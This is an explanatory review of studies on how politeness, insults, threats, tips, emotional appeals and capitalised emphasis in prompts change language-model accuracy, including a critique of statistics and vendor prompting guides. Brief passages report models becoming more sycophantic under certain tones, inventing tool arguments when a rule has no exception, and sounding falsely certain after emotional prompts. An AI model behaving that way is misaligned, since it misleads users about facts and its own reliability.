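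The order of the politeness levels is less certain in English than in Chinese or Japanese. Native speakers ranked the eight prompts from 1 (rudest) to 8 (politest), so the rudest prompt would have averaged 1 if they had all agreed. It averaged 1.07 in Chinese and 1.18 in Japanese, but 2.00 in English. English levels 5, 6 and 7 all averaged between 5.4 and 6. A drop from level 7 to level 5 is barely noticeable in English, though it is a clear change of register in Japanese.

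Some forms of courtesy also have no close equivalent in other languages. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of machine-translated emails, describes how Japanese writers often apologise briefly before a request or play down their own abilities, with phrases such as "Although I am still inexperienced". Translated literally into an English prompt, this would sound strangely humble. In *The Honorific Effect* (2024), ChatGPT-3.5 gave longer physics explanations when the prompt addressed it with "-senpai", a suffix for a senior student or colleague, or "-shishou", for a master who teaches. The study attributes this to the model's association of these words with education. If so, the suffix indicates who is teaching whom as well as expressing courtesy.

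### Five kinds of prompt in English, Hindi and Spanish

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) applied Brown and Levinson's categories directly and added two kinds of impoliteness from Jonathan Culpeper, a linguist who studied how people attack face deliberately. Their prompt collection, PLUM, has 100 prompts for each of the five categories in each of English, Hindi and Spanish. They sent all 1,500 prompts to Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 three times, with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after an impolite one, which gave 22,500 prompt-response pairs.

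The table gives the average quality score for each category, from 0 to 1, calculated from the five models' published scores.

| Category | English example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Negative politeness | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain" | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
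| Positive impoliteness | "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Negative impoliteness | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Bald on record | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

The plain command scored highest in English, and both impolite categories scored at least as high as both polite ones, though these differences were not statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless says that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%. That figure comes from varying the tone of the earlier conversation. Llama 3 averaged 0.639 in English after a polite history, 10.6% higher than the 0.578 it averaged after an impolite one. All five models did better in English after a polite history, by an average of 5.6%. In Spanish, three of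 the five did better after an impolite one.

Mehta and colleagues tested the differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between conditions with the spread within them. In English, only history had a significant effect (p = 0.019), and polite and impolite histories differed significantly. In Hindi, neither history nor category had a significant effect. In Spanish, category had a significant effect (p = 0.001), and both kinds of impoliteness scored significantly higher than positive politeness. The analysis used each model's average in each condition as one observation, which reduced the 22,500 pairs to 75 numbers per language. It also treated those numbers as unrelated, although the same five models appear in every condition. The large differences between models therefore count as noise and can hide a small effect of tone.

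The score is the average of eight automatic measures: coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness to the prompt, retention of context, absence of toxicity, conciseness and readability. Coherence measures how similar in meaning each sentence is to the next, and clarity is the share of sentences that a grammar program accepts. None of the measures checks facts, so a fluent but wrong explanation of quantum entanglement could score well. Some of the tools also suit only English, since the readability formula uses constants for English sentence and syllable lengths and the grammar program was trained on English examples. The lower scores for Hindi and Spanish are therefore weak evidence of worse answers, and the preference for rude prompts in Spanish needs to be tested with human readers or an answer key.

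### The Penn State insult on three other models

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, returned to multiple-choice questions and took their wording from the first Penn State paper. Very polite prompts opened with "Would you be so kind" and very rude ones with the "poor creature" insult. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects: anatomy, astronomy, college biology, US history, philosophy and professional law. Each model answered each question ten times per tone. Their statistical tests compared tones question by question, whereas the Penn State t-tests compared runs.

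With six subjects and three models, there were 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and the other two tones. Neutral or very polite prompts did better in 27, very rude prompts did better in five, and four were ties. Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, all of them between neutral and very rude prompts:

- GPT-4o mini in philosophy, by 3.1 points
- Llama 4 Scout in philosophy, by 3.2 points
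- Llama 4 Scout in professional law, by 1.9 points

Cai and colleagues did not adjust for making 36 comparisons. At the 5% level, about two of these would be significant by chance even if tone had no effect. A standard correction would require p below 0.0014. The published intervals imply p of about 0.007 for the strongest of the three significant results, so none would remain significant.

The direction of the differences is better evidence, because very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 15 of 18 cases. If each case were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. The models answered the same questions, so the cases are not fully independent and the true probability is probably higher.

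The team then combined the subjects into two groups, science and humanities. Three of the 12 combined comparisons with very rude prompts were significant, a larger share than before, although the team wrote that the effects of tone diminished and largely lost significance. The strongest result in the study was for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points higher on the 1,015 humanities questions with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, a difference of about 20 questions. The interval of 0.7 to 3.1 points implies p ≈ 0.002, which would remain significant after a correction for 12 tests.

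### Large effects on single questions

Tone can change a model's accuracy on individual questions much more than it changes the average. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you" on each of their 198 questions, with 100 attempts per wording. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The published table does not show which wording did better on each question.

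The average effect of a wording is the sum of its effects on the individual questions, divided by the number of questions:

average effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ is the change in the success rate on the first question, and so on. Gains and losses have opposite signs, so they offset each other. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction for GPT-4o. Success rates on these 20 questions changed by 36 percentage points on average. The changes add up to 3.15 questions in one direction and 3.99 in the other. The difference of 0.84 of a question moves the average over all 198 questions by 0.4 points.

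If every attempt were independent, chance would be very unlikely to produce the largest of these differences, and 17 of the 20 would remain significant after correcting for 198 tests. But attempts made close together may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the prompt, such as the provider's hardware. Comparing two separate batches of 100 attempts with the same wording would show how much of the difference arises without any change of tone.

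Across the whole question set, the effect of using "Please" or "I order you" depended on the model and on how many of the 100 attempts at a question had to be correct. GPT-4o answered the same share of questions correctly on all 100 attempts with either wording. When a majority was enough, "I order you" led by 4 points for GPT-4o (p = 0.065), and "Please" led by 6.6 points for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.006). The GPT-4o mini result was the only significant difference in the six comparisons of these two wordings. A developer can't use such a pattern to choose a tone, because nobody knows in advance which wording will suit a new question.

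### A coding test with a 2026 model

Most of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced. In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that year, alongside Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. They gave the models coding tasks in five tones and scored the results for correctness from 1 to 10. Neutral prompts had the highest average score, 5.88. Sarcastic prompts scored 9.0% lower, polite ones 4.7% lower and threatening ones 1.5% lower.

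These losses are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points on the scale. Tone also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which rose by 36.4% with polite prompts and 82.5% with sarcastic ones. The abstract averages the three models together and does not give the number of tasks or the scoring method. CodeGemma is much older and smaller than Opus 4.6 and could account for most of the change, so the result does not show that a leading 2026 model writes worse code for polite users.

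### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Material | Tones | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Should We Respect LLMs?* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one model per language | 5,200 to 5,700 questions per language, plus summaries and bias tests | Eight levels | Answer key for the questions | Strong insult lowers most scores, with little effect on GPT-4 |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 198 science questions | "Please", "I order you" | Answer key | Large changes on single questions, mostly small ones overall |
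| Cai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | 1,446 questions in six subjects | Very polite, neutral, very rude | Answer key | Very rude usually slightly worse |
| Mehta and colleagues | Five models | 1,500 open-ended prompts in three languages | Five categories, three histories | Eight automatic measures | Polite history better in English, rude prompts better in Spanish |
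| Jagannathan and Mirchandani | Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5, CodeGemma | Coding tasks | Five tones | Correctness from 1 to 10 | Neutral best |

The strength of the insult explains part of the disagreement. In the 2024 study, when the prompt changed from a curt command to an insult with a threat, GPT-3.5's score fell by 5 points in English and 7 in Japanese, and Llama 2's fell by almost 23. But this can't explain why Cai and colleagues got a different result from the first Penn State test, since they used one of the same insults and the same surrounding instruction.

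Newer models might be less sensitive to tone. In the 2024 English test, every model received the same prompts and questions, so the results can be compared fairly. From the most polite prompt to the rudest, Llama 2 lost 27 points and GPT-3.5 lost 8, while GPT-4 gained less than one. The later models in the study by Cai and colleagues changed by about 2 points at most in any subject between very polite and very rude prompts, but they received a milder insult. However, GPT-5-nano, which is newer than all of these models, lost 11 points under threat in the May 2026 Penn State test.

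Cai and colleagues suggest that tone matters more in the humanities, where questions call for more interpretation, but their combined results support this for only one model. The gap between very polite and very rude prompts was larger in the humanities for Llama 4 Scout, but larger in science for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study also used more than twice as many humanities questions as science questions, which makes an effect of the same size easier to detect in the humanities.

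Some researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's replies, and the prompt's tone could affect its grades. This would not explain the conflicting multiple-choice results, which were all scored with answer keys. A related problem could affect PLUM, whose measure of responsiveness compares the reply with the prompt. An insult in the prompt could change the score even if the reply stayed the same. Scoring every reply against a neutral version of the prompt would prevent this.

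The number of questions accounts for more of the conflict with the first Penn State result than any of these. Judging by the intervals that Cai and colleagues published, the difference in accuracy between very polite and very rude prompts varied across questions with a standard deviation of 14 to 19 points, depending on the model and the group of subjects. The margin of error of an average is roughly twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. With similar variation, a 50-question test has a margin of 4 to 5 points in either direction, so it could easily show a four-point advantage for rudeness or politeness even if tone had no average effect.

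## Threats, rewards, emotional appeals and emphatic wording

Some superficial cues raise the stakes of a request or emphasize it. A user can promise a tip, threaten a penalty, claim that their job depends on the answer or put an instruction in capitals, and can do any of these politely. Early papers on these cues, from 2023 and 2024, reported gains that look far larger than any effect of politeness, though much of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated the gains.

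### Encouraging and discouraging sentences

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, wrote 11 sentences to add to the end of a prompt and called the method EmotionPrompt. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Others question the answer ("You'd better be sure.") or encourage the model ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence."). They drew on psychological research into motivation, including work on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task.

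They tested the sentences on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. The tests used 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction benchmark and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench, a collection meant to be too difficult for most models. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite approach with five of the same models and the same two sets of tasks. Their ten sentences use discouraging language such as "weak point" and "beyond your skill", compare the model with other people, or mention jealousy, regret and boredom. They reported relative improvements of 12.89% and 46.25% on the two sets.

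#### How a gain of a few points becomes 115%

A relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score:

relative gain = (new score − old score) ÷ old score

When the original score is close to zero, a small improvement produces a large percentage gain. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is the result of random guessing and 100 is the level of human experts. Llama 2 scored 0.06 with the original prompts and 2.05 with the best emotional sentences, a gain of about two points, or about 3,300% in relative terms.

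The 115% figure has a similar origin. Li and colleagues used two versions of each BIG-Bench prompt, one written by human experts and one written by a language model using a method called APE. The best emotional sentences raised the average score from 10.16 to 11.92 with the human-written prompts, a gain of 17%, and from 2.39 to 7.47 with the machine-written prompts, a gain of 213%. The average of the two gains is 115%. Even then, the machine-written prompts scored lower than the human-written ones with nothing added, so the emotional sentences only partly made up for poor prompts.

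The table gives average scores across all models in each study. The Instruction Induction scores are percentages of correct answers for the human-written prompts.

| Study and test | Original prompt | Average of the added sentences | Best of the added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| EmotionPrompt, the same with five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
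| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| NegativePrompt, the same with five worked examples | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |
| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 7.72 | 10.28 | 12.67 |

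All four headline percentages come from the last column, which uses the sentences that scored best. Choosing the best sentence after seeing the scores raises the result even if none of the sentences works. The highest of 11 random values from a normal distribution is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 11 useless sentences would appear to add almost 5 points.

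A fair test would choose the sentence on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. The choice might not carry over, because the career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. The best sentence on BIG-Bench combined emotional wording with instructions to give a confidence score and briefly explain the answer. Those instructions may account for all of its gain.

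The column of averages better shows what a developer could expect from adding one of these sentences. With human-written prompts and no worked examples, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The best evidence for the sentences comes from the prompts with five worked examples, where the discouraging sentences added 4.7 points on average and raised the scores of all five models, and the encouraging ones added 2 points. If both kinds help, whether a sentence is encouraging or discouraging can't matter much. Neither study compared its sentences with an equally long neutral one, which would have shown whether any extra text has the same effect.

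Another reason for doubt is that Llama 2's scores for the original prompts differed widely between the two studies. With worked examples and no emotional sentence, it scored 5.08 in the first study and 59.39 in the second, although the studies used the same tasks and share two authors. They may have used different versions or settings of the model. In the first study, adding examples to the prompt also lowered its score from 33 to 5, which suggests a problem with how its replies were formatted or marked. These differences are far larger than the effect of any emotional sentence.

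#### Human ratings and truthfulness

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people, most of them students in their early twenties, to rate GPT-4's replies to 30 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility averaged 10.9% higher with the emotional prompts. The ratings varied a lot between people, which the team attributed to the criteria being subjective.

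In one of the two failures they describe, GPT-4 sounded more certain when given the emotional prompt. It used words such as "completely" and "will not", while its ordinary reply had "generally" and "may even be". The team suggests that telling the model something is important leads it to choose unambiguous language. The firmer wording could mislead a worried user into thinking the answer is more reliable.

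The team's truthfulness test shows that the share of true replies can mislead on its own, because a reply that asserts nothing can't be false. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and automatic graders mark each reply as true or false and as informative or not. On average across the 11 sentences, ChatGPT's share of true replies rose from 75% to 80% and its share of informative ones from 53% to 68%. Vicuna, a smaller model, also gave more true replies (82%, up from 77%), but its share of informative ones fell from 32% to 5%. When one of the sentences asked Vicuna whether this was its final answer, the graders marked every reply as true and none as informative.

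Li and colleagues concluded from their results that language models have emotional intelligence. Higher scores are weak evidence for that, and measurements of how models represent emotion internally are a more direct test.

### Tips and penalties in the 26 principles

Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023), in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4*, published 26 rules for writing prompts. Most are ordinary advice, such as naming the audience or including examples. Four of them concern tone, stakes or emphasis:

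- Skip "please" and "thank you" if you prefer concise answers.
- Add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!"
- Include the phrases "Your task is" and "You MUST".
- Include the phrase "You will be penalized".

For GPT-4, the paper reported average improvements of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy. These averages cover all the principles, including those that add useful information, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a tip or a penalty. The paper's opening illustration combines the promise of a tip with a request for a simple explanation, and that request alone would change the reply.

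Bsharat and colleagues tested each principle on 20 questions. For each question, human evaluators compared one reply to the ordinary prompt with one reply to the altered prompt. The paper defines its quality score as a percentage increase in quality, but it also describes one principle as having improved every question, which suggests that the score counts improved questions. If so, the score would be above zero even if the two prompts were identical, because replies vary and evaluators would sometimes prefer the second. Twenty questions also leave a wide margin of error. If a principle improved ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 27% to 73%.

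One of Bsharat and colleagues' examples shows how much their results depend on the evaluators. For a principle that asks for unbiased answers, they present two GPT-4 replies about climate change. The ordinary reply attributes it mainly to human activities. The reply they count as improved adds that, according to some, human influence "might not be as significant as believed". Some readers would call that reply worse. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other evaluators might reach different results.

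The advice to drop politeness applies to people who want shorter answers. It is not a claim that courtesy makes answers less accurate. The list appears a second time, sorted by category, but there the rule omits the condition about shorter answers. A reader who copied it from the second list would come away with broader advice than the first list gives.

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke and colleagues, August 2025) later examined threats and tips on a larger scale. In the 570-question Penn State test, the threatening tone lowered three models' scores and slightly raised a fourth's.

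### Emotional prefixes on newer models

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard University and Bryn Mawr College, is the largest recent test of emotional appeals. The researchers put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of each question. A fearful one reads "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" and an angry one "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0 on six benchmarks covering school mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

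Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and no emotion helped consistently. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could make one model more accurate and another less accurate. This is plausible because an angry statement could change how a model interprets a story about people but is irrelevant to an arithmetic problem.

The mathematics results also include a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The table shows accuracy without a prefix and the lowest and highest accuracy among the six emotions. The last column gives the corresponding range when the researchers also paraphrased the question.

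| Model | No prefix | With an emotional prefix | With a paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62% to 95.42% | 88.36% to 93.47% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87% to 94.90% | 86.96% to 92.19% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62% to 95.12% | 87.18% to 93.32% |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74% to 94.15% | 86.66% to 92.65% |

An angry prefix lowered GPT-OSS's score by 1.8 points, the largest change from any prefix. Paraphrasing the problems lowered every score, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. A paraphrase can make a problem harder or introduce an error, so sensitivity to wording may not explain the whole loss. Still, the results suggest that stating the problem clearly matters more for getting correct answers than the user's mood does.

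Zhao and colleagues considered whether their emotional wording was too weak, and whether sentences written by a language model lack the force of real feeling. On medical questions, they compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Stronger wording produced only small further changes, with no consistent direction across models. They also tested sentences written by four graduate students on 219 medical questions, and accuracy was similar to that with the model-written sentences.

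The study tests the general claim that emotional language improves performance. On these newer models, no single emotion improved performance when used throughout. The study's prefixes differ from the career sentence in the 2023 experiment because they express a feeling, while the career sentence states that the answer has consequences. The study also includes no tips or threats.

#### Choosing an emotion for each question

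A small average effect can hide gains and losses on individual questions, as it did when Meincke and colleagues tested "Please" and "I order you". Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit such differences between questions with EmotionRL, a program that predicts the best emotion for each question.

The researchers first ran the main model on every training question with each of the six emotions and recorded which answers were correct. They then trained a small neural network to predict which emotions would lead to a correct answer, based on a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, the network picks one emotion, and the main model answers once with that emotion's prefix.

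The network learns only from questions where the emotion changes the result. Its training target for emotion k is:

weight of k = exp(rₖ) ÷ [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r₆)]

r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The published formula first subtracts the average of the six r values, which cancels out.) If all six answers are correct or all six are wrong, each emotion gets a weight of one sixth and the network learns no preference. If only fear leads to a correct answer, fear gets 35% and each of the others 13%. Most questions get the same result with every emotion, so the network can learn from only a minority of them.

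On five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or exceeded the average result of using one fixed emotion, and the researchers describe its gains as modest. Fixed emotions often lowered accuracy, so that average is easy to beat. The researchers also take the result as evidence that the differences between emotions are more than noise. A stronger test would have the network select from six unemotional rewordings. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from having several versions to choose from, and adding anger or fear to a question would be unnecessary.

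### What developers advise about emphasis

Capitals and words such as "MUST" appear most often in system prompts, where a developer wants the model to follow a rule in every conversation. The companies that make the models publish guides to writing these prompts, based on their own experience and customers' reports. The guides' advice on emphasis doesn't include sample sizes or comparisons that an outsider could check.

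OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* says that capitals and "incentives like bribes or tips" are generally unnecessary. It recommends starting without them and adding them only if a particular prompt needs them. It also warns that GPT-4.1 may follow existing prompts that use them "too strictly", because the model takes instructions more literally than earlier models and infers fewer unstated rules.

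The same guide describes a typical failure in which a developer tells a model that it must call a tool (a program the model can use, such as a database search) before it responds to the user. If the user hasn't supplied the details the tool needs, the model makes them up or calls the tool with empty fields, because the rule has no exception. OpenAI recommends adding that the model should ask the user for missing information, which changes what the rule covers but not its tone.

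OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives an example from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, whose system prompt said, "Be THOROUGH when gathering information. Make sure you have the FULL picture before replying." This had worked well with older models, which needed the encouragement. GPT-5 already gathered a lot of information by default, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly when it could have answered directly. After softening the wording and removing "maximize" from the section's label, Cursor saw GPT-5 make better decisions about when to search.

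Cursor changed several things at once, so the effect of the capitals can't be isolated from its experience. "Make sure you have the full picture" is an instruction to search a lot, even in lower case. The revised section still has one word in capitals, "USER", which apparently did no harm.

Anthropic gives similar advice for its Claude models. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026), a collection of research notes, quotes the company's guidance for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Prompts that developers wrote to stop older models from neglecting a tool may cause "overtriggering", or using the tool when it isn't needed. Anthropic tells developers to "dial back any aggressive language" and gives "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." as an example of what to change.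 *Official Claude Prompting*, a newsletter article about the guidance for Opus 4.5, gives the replacement as "Use this tool when..."

#### Why emphasis that once helped can cause overuse

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that emphasis always multiplies the odds of a tool call by six, whether or not the call is useful. Suppose also that an older model tends to underuse the tool, while a newer one uses it readily.

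| Model and instruction | Uses the tool when it is needed | Uses the tool when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain | 50% | 4% |
| Older model, emphatic | 86% | 20% |
| Newer model, plain | 95% | 20% |
| Newer model, emphatic | 99% | 60% |

Emphasis raises the older model's rate of useful calls by 36 points and its rate of needless calls by 16. The newer model already makes almost all the useful calls, so the same emphasis raises that rate by only 4 points, but it raises the rate of needless calls by 40. A developer who tests only the cases where the tool is needed would see a large improvement in the older model and a small one in the newer model, and would miss the increase in needless calls.

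Emphasis also doesn't show the model which of two conflicting rules matters more. OpenAI warns that contradictory instructions harm GPT-5 more than other models because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. Its example is a medical booking assistant that must always look up the patient's profile before doing anything else but must also tell patients to call 911 immediately in an emergency. Writing both rules in capitals would not resolve the conflict, but adding "except in an emergency" to the first would.

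#### Rewriting a shouted instruction

The following instruction, made up for illustration, could belong to an online shop's support assistant:

> CRITICAL: You MUST ALWAYS check the order database before answering!!!

A customer who asks about opening hours would trigger a pointless search. Another who asks where their parcel is, without giving an order number, might cause the assistant to search for a number it has made up. A plain version could read:

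> Look up the order before answering questions about its price, contents or delivery date, because these can change after purchase. If the customer has not given an order number, ask for it. Answer general questions, such as opening hours, without a search.

The first sentence limits the rule to certain questions and gives a reason, which helps with cases the developer didn't list. For example, whether an order will arrive as one parcel or two can also change, so the assistant should look it up. The second sentence covers missing information, as in OpenAI's remedy, and the third rules out the needless search.

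The plain version is longer than the original and differs from it in both tone and content. To find out which difference matters, a developer could test four prompts: the short rule and the detailed rule, each with and without capitals. The test should include questions that need a search and questions that don't, and count both missed and unnecessary searches. If the detailed rule worked equally well with or without capitals, the capitals would be unnecessary.

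#### Where strong wording remains in the guides

The companies still recommend strong wording in some cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide says the model sometimes resists very long, repetitive work, such as analysing hundreds of items one by one, and recommends instructing it "strongly" to produce the full output. Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models suggested the prompt "Don't hold back. Give it your all." for more elaborate web designs. This resembles the encouragement in EmotionPrompt, but it also makes clear that the user wants something ambitious, which a request for a web page alone doesn't. The same guide lists more specific alternatives, such as asking for as many relevant features as possible.

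Newer advice puts more weight on specific conditions than on emphasis. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers of coding assistants to be explicit about the tests they expect, the criteria for acceptable work and when the model should continue or ask for help, none of which requires emphatic wording.

### The threatening prompt in Windsurf

In February 2025, a system prompt that combined most of these cues turned up in Windsurf, a code editor made by Codeium. After hearing about the odd prompt, Willison confirmed it was there by installing the editor, extracting the readable text from one of its program files and searching for the word "cancer" (*Leaked Windsurf prompt*, 2025).

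The prompt described the model as an "expert coder who desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". According to the prompt, Codeium had allowed the model to pretend to be an AI that helps with coding, and its predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves". The model would receive $1 billion if it completed the user's task well and made no unnecessary changes. The text combines an emotional appeal, an implied threat and a reward with two useful instructions, to check the work and to change only what the task requires.

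Andy Zhang, an engineer at Windsurf, replied that the prompt was "purely for r&d and isn't used for cascade or anything production". Cascade is the editor's coding assistant. This is consistent with what Willison found, since a program file can contain text that the program never sends to a model. If Zhang is right, the prompt reached customers' computers but did not affect their conversations.

Willison wrote that such prompts had been popular a couple of years earlier, and that he had assumed newer models no longer needed them. He wondered whether Codeium had evaluations showing that they still helped. Zhang did not mention any in reply. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the sample system prompt for a similar job is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." A developer could add Windsurf's two useful instructions to that sentence and omit the story about a sick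 mother, a dead predecessor and a billion dollars.

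## Why wording that adds no information changes the answer

Researchers have measured the effects of tone more often than they have explained them. In their first paper, Dobariya and Kumar wrote that a politeness phrase is "just a string of words to the LLM", and that they did not know whether its emotional content matters. At least six explanations are possible, and several could be true of the same model. Their predictions differ, so experiments can help tell them apart.

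### Every token enters the calculation

A language model works through a prompt in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, relevant or not. The model computes a relevance score s for each available token and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The exponential function is always positive, so a weight can be tiny but never zero. Suppose one useful number in the question scores 5 and each of the ten tokens in an insult scores 0. The number gets 94% of the weight and the insult gets the other 6%.

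Dobariya and Kumar write in their May 2026 paper that a human expert can consciously ignore a threat, but in a language model "every token influences every output". Every token does affect the calculation, but the final answer may still stay the same. If a model gives option A a probability of 41% and option B 40%, a prefix that raises the odds of B against A by a fifth will change the answer. The same prefix won't change the answer if A has 90% and B has 5%. Irrelevant text should therefore change answers most often when two options are almost tied, and it should help on some questions and hurt on others. This fits the results of Meincke and colleagues, who found large changes on single questions that mostly cancelled out in the average.

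If tone changes answers only because it changes the wording, a nonsense prefix should change as many answers as an insult of the same length, and accuracy should not follow the order of politeness. Research on formatting supports this explanation, because changes such as an added line break affect answers but have no tone. The best-known figure is the 76-point change in accuracy that Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023. It is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect, and it comes from models of that period.

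Later models vary in how sensitive they are to irrelevant wording. On the 570-question Penn State test, tone hardly changed GPT-4o's scores but greatly changed GPT-5-nano's. The test kept the format the same, so it can't show whether formatting still affects newer models as strongly.

### Familiar wording may work better

A model may handle a prompt better when the wording resembles text it has often seen. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually appeared, then:

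perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of an invented prefix. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a rare word such as "gofer", with a probability of 0.001, the product falls to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

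Dobariya and Kumar (2025) suggested perplexity as a possible explanation for their results, citing an argument by Gonen and colleagues (2022) that prompts with lower perplexity may perform better. If so, accuracy should rise as perplexity falls, even among prompts with the same tone, and a prompt with a common insult should do better than one with an unusual courtesy.

Yin and colleagues similarly explained some of their Chinese and Japanese results by the wording usual in exams. The first Penn State result fits this explanation less well. The group of prefixes that included the "poor creature" insult scored highest, although the insult is probably a rarer way to introduce an exam question than "Please answer the following question". That group led by only two questions, so the result is weak evidence against the explanation.

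Dobariya and Kumar also cite Yauney and colleagues (2023), who found that measures of how similar a task is to a model's training data did not correlate with accuracy, or even with each other. This challenges the broader claim that models do well on tasks that resemble their training data. It is only indirect evidence about tone, because tests of tone compare different wordings of the same task.

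Another difficulty is that a short prefix hardly affects the perplexity of a long prompt. If ten tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 90 tokens with a perplexity of 4, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 4.7. An experiment would have to measure the prefix's perplexity separately and check whether the prefix makes the question that follows harder to predict.

### Tone can stand in for directness or length

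Rude and polite prompts usually differ in more than tone. A rude prompt is often a direct command, while a polite one may be phrased as a question about whether the model will help. The two may also differ in length, and a curt prompt can imply that the reply should be short. If these differences cause the tone effect, it should disappear when researchers compare rude and polite prompts that are equally direct, equally long and equally clear about the length of the reply.

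The evidence that rude prompts work by implying a demand for brevity is good for reply length but much weaker for accuracy. Bennett traced much of the reduction in length to instructions to be brief. In the first Penn State test, however, GPT-4o replied with one letter whatever the tone, so a curt prompt had no written reasoning to shorten. An implied demand for brevity therefore can't explain why very rude prompts scored four points higher.

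Directness is harder to rule out as an explanation. In their May paper, Dobariya and Kumar note that GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano did best with neutral prompts, and they suggest that these models prefer "direct, clear, concise, and firm instructions". But Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with the same prompts. The neutral prompts also had no prefix, so the test can't separate the benefit of directness from that of having less text to process.

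### What follows an insult in human writing

Models learn from text that includes many questions with replies. If careful answers follow courteous questions more often than insulting ones, a model could learn that connection. Suppose 70% of the replies to courteous questions in that text were correct, but only 50% of the replies to insulting ones. A model that imitated the text perfectly would make more mistakes after an insult, even on questions it could answer correctly.

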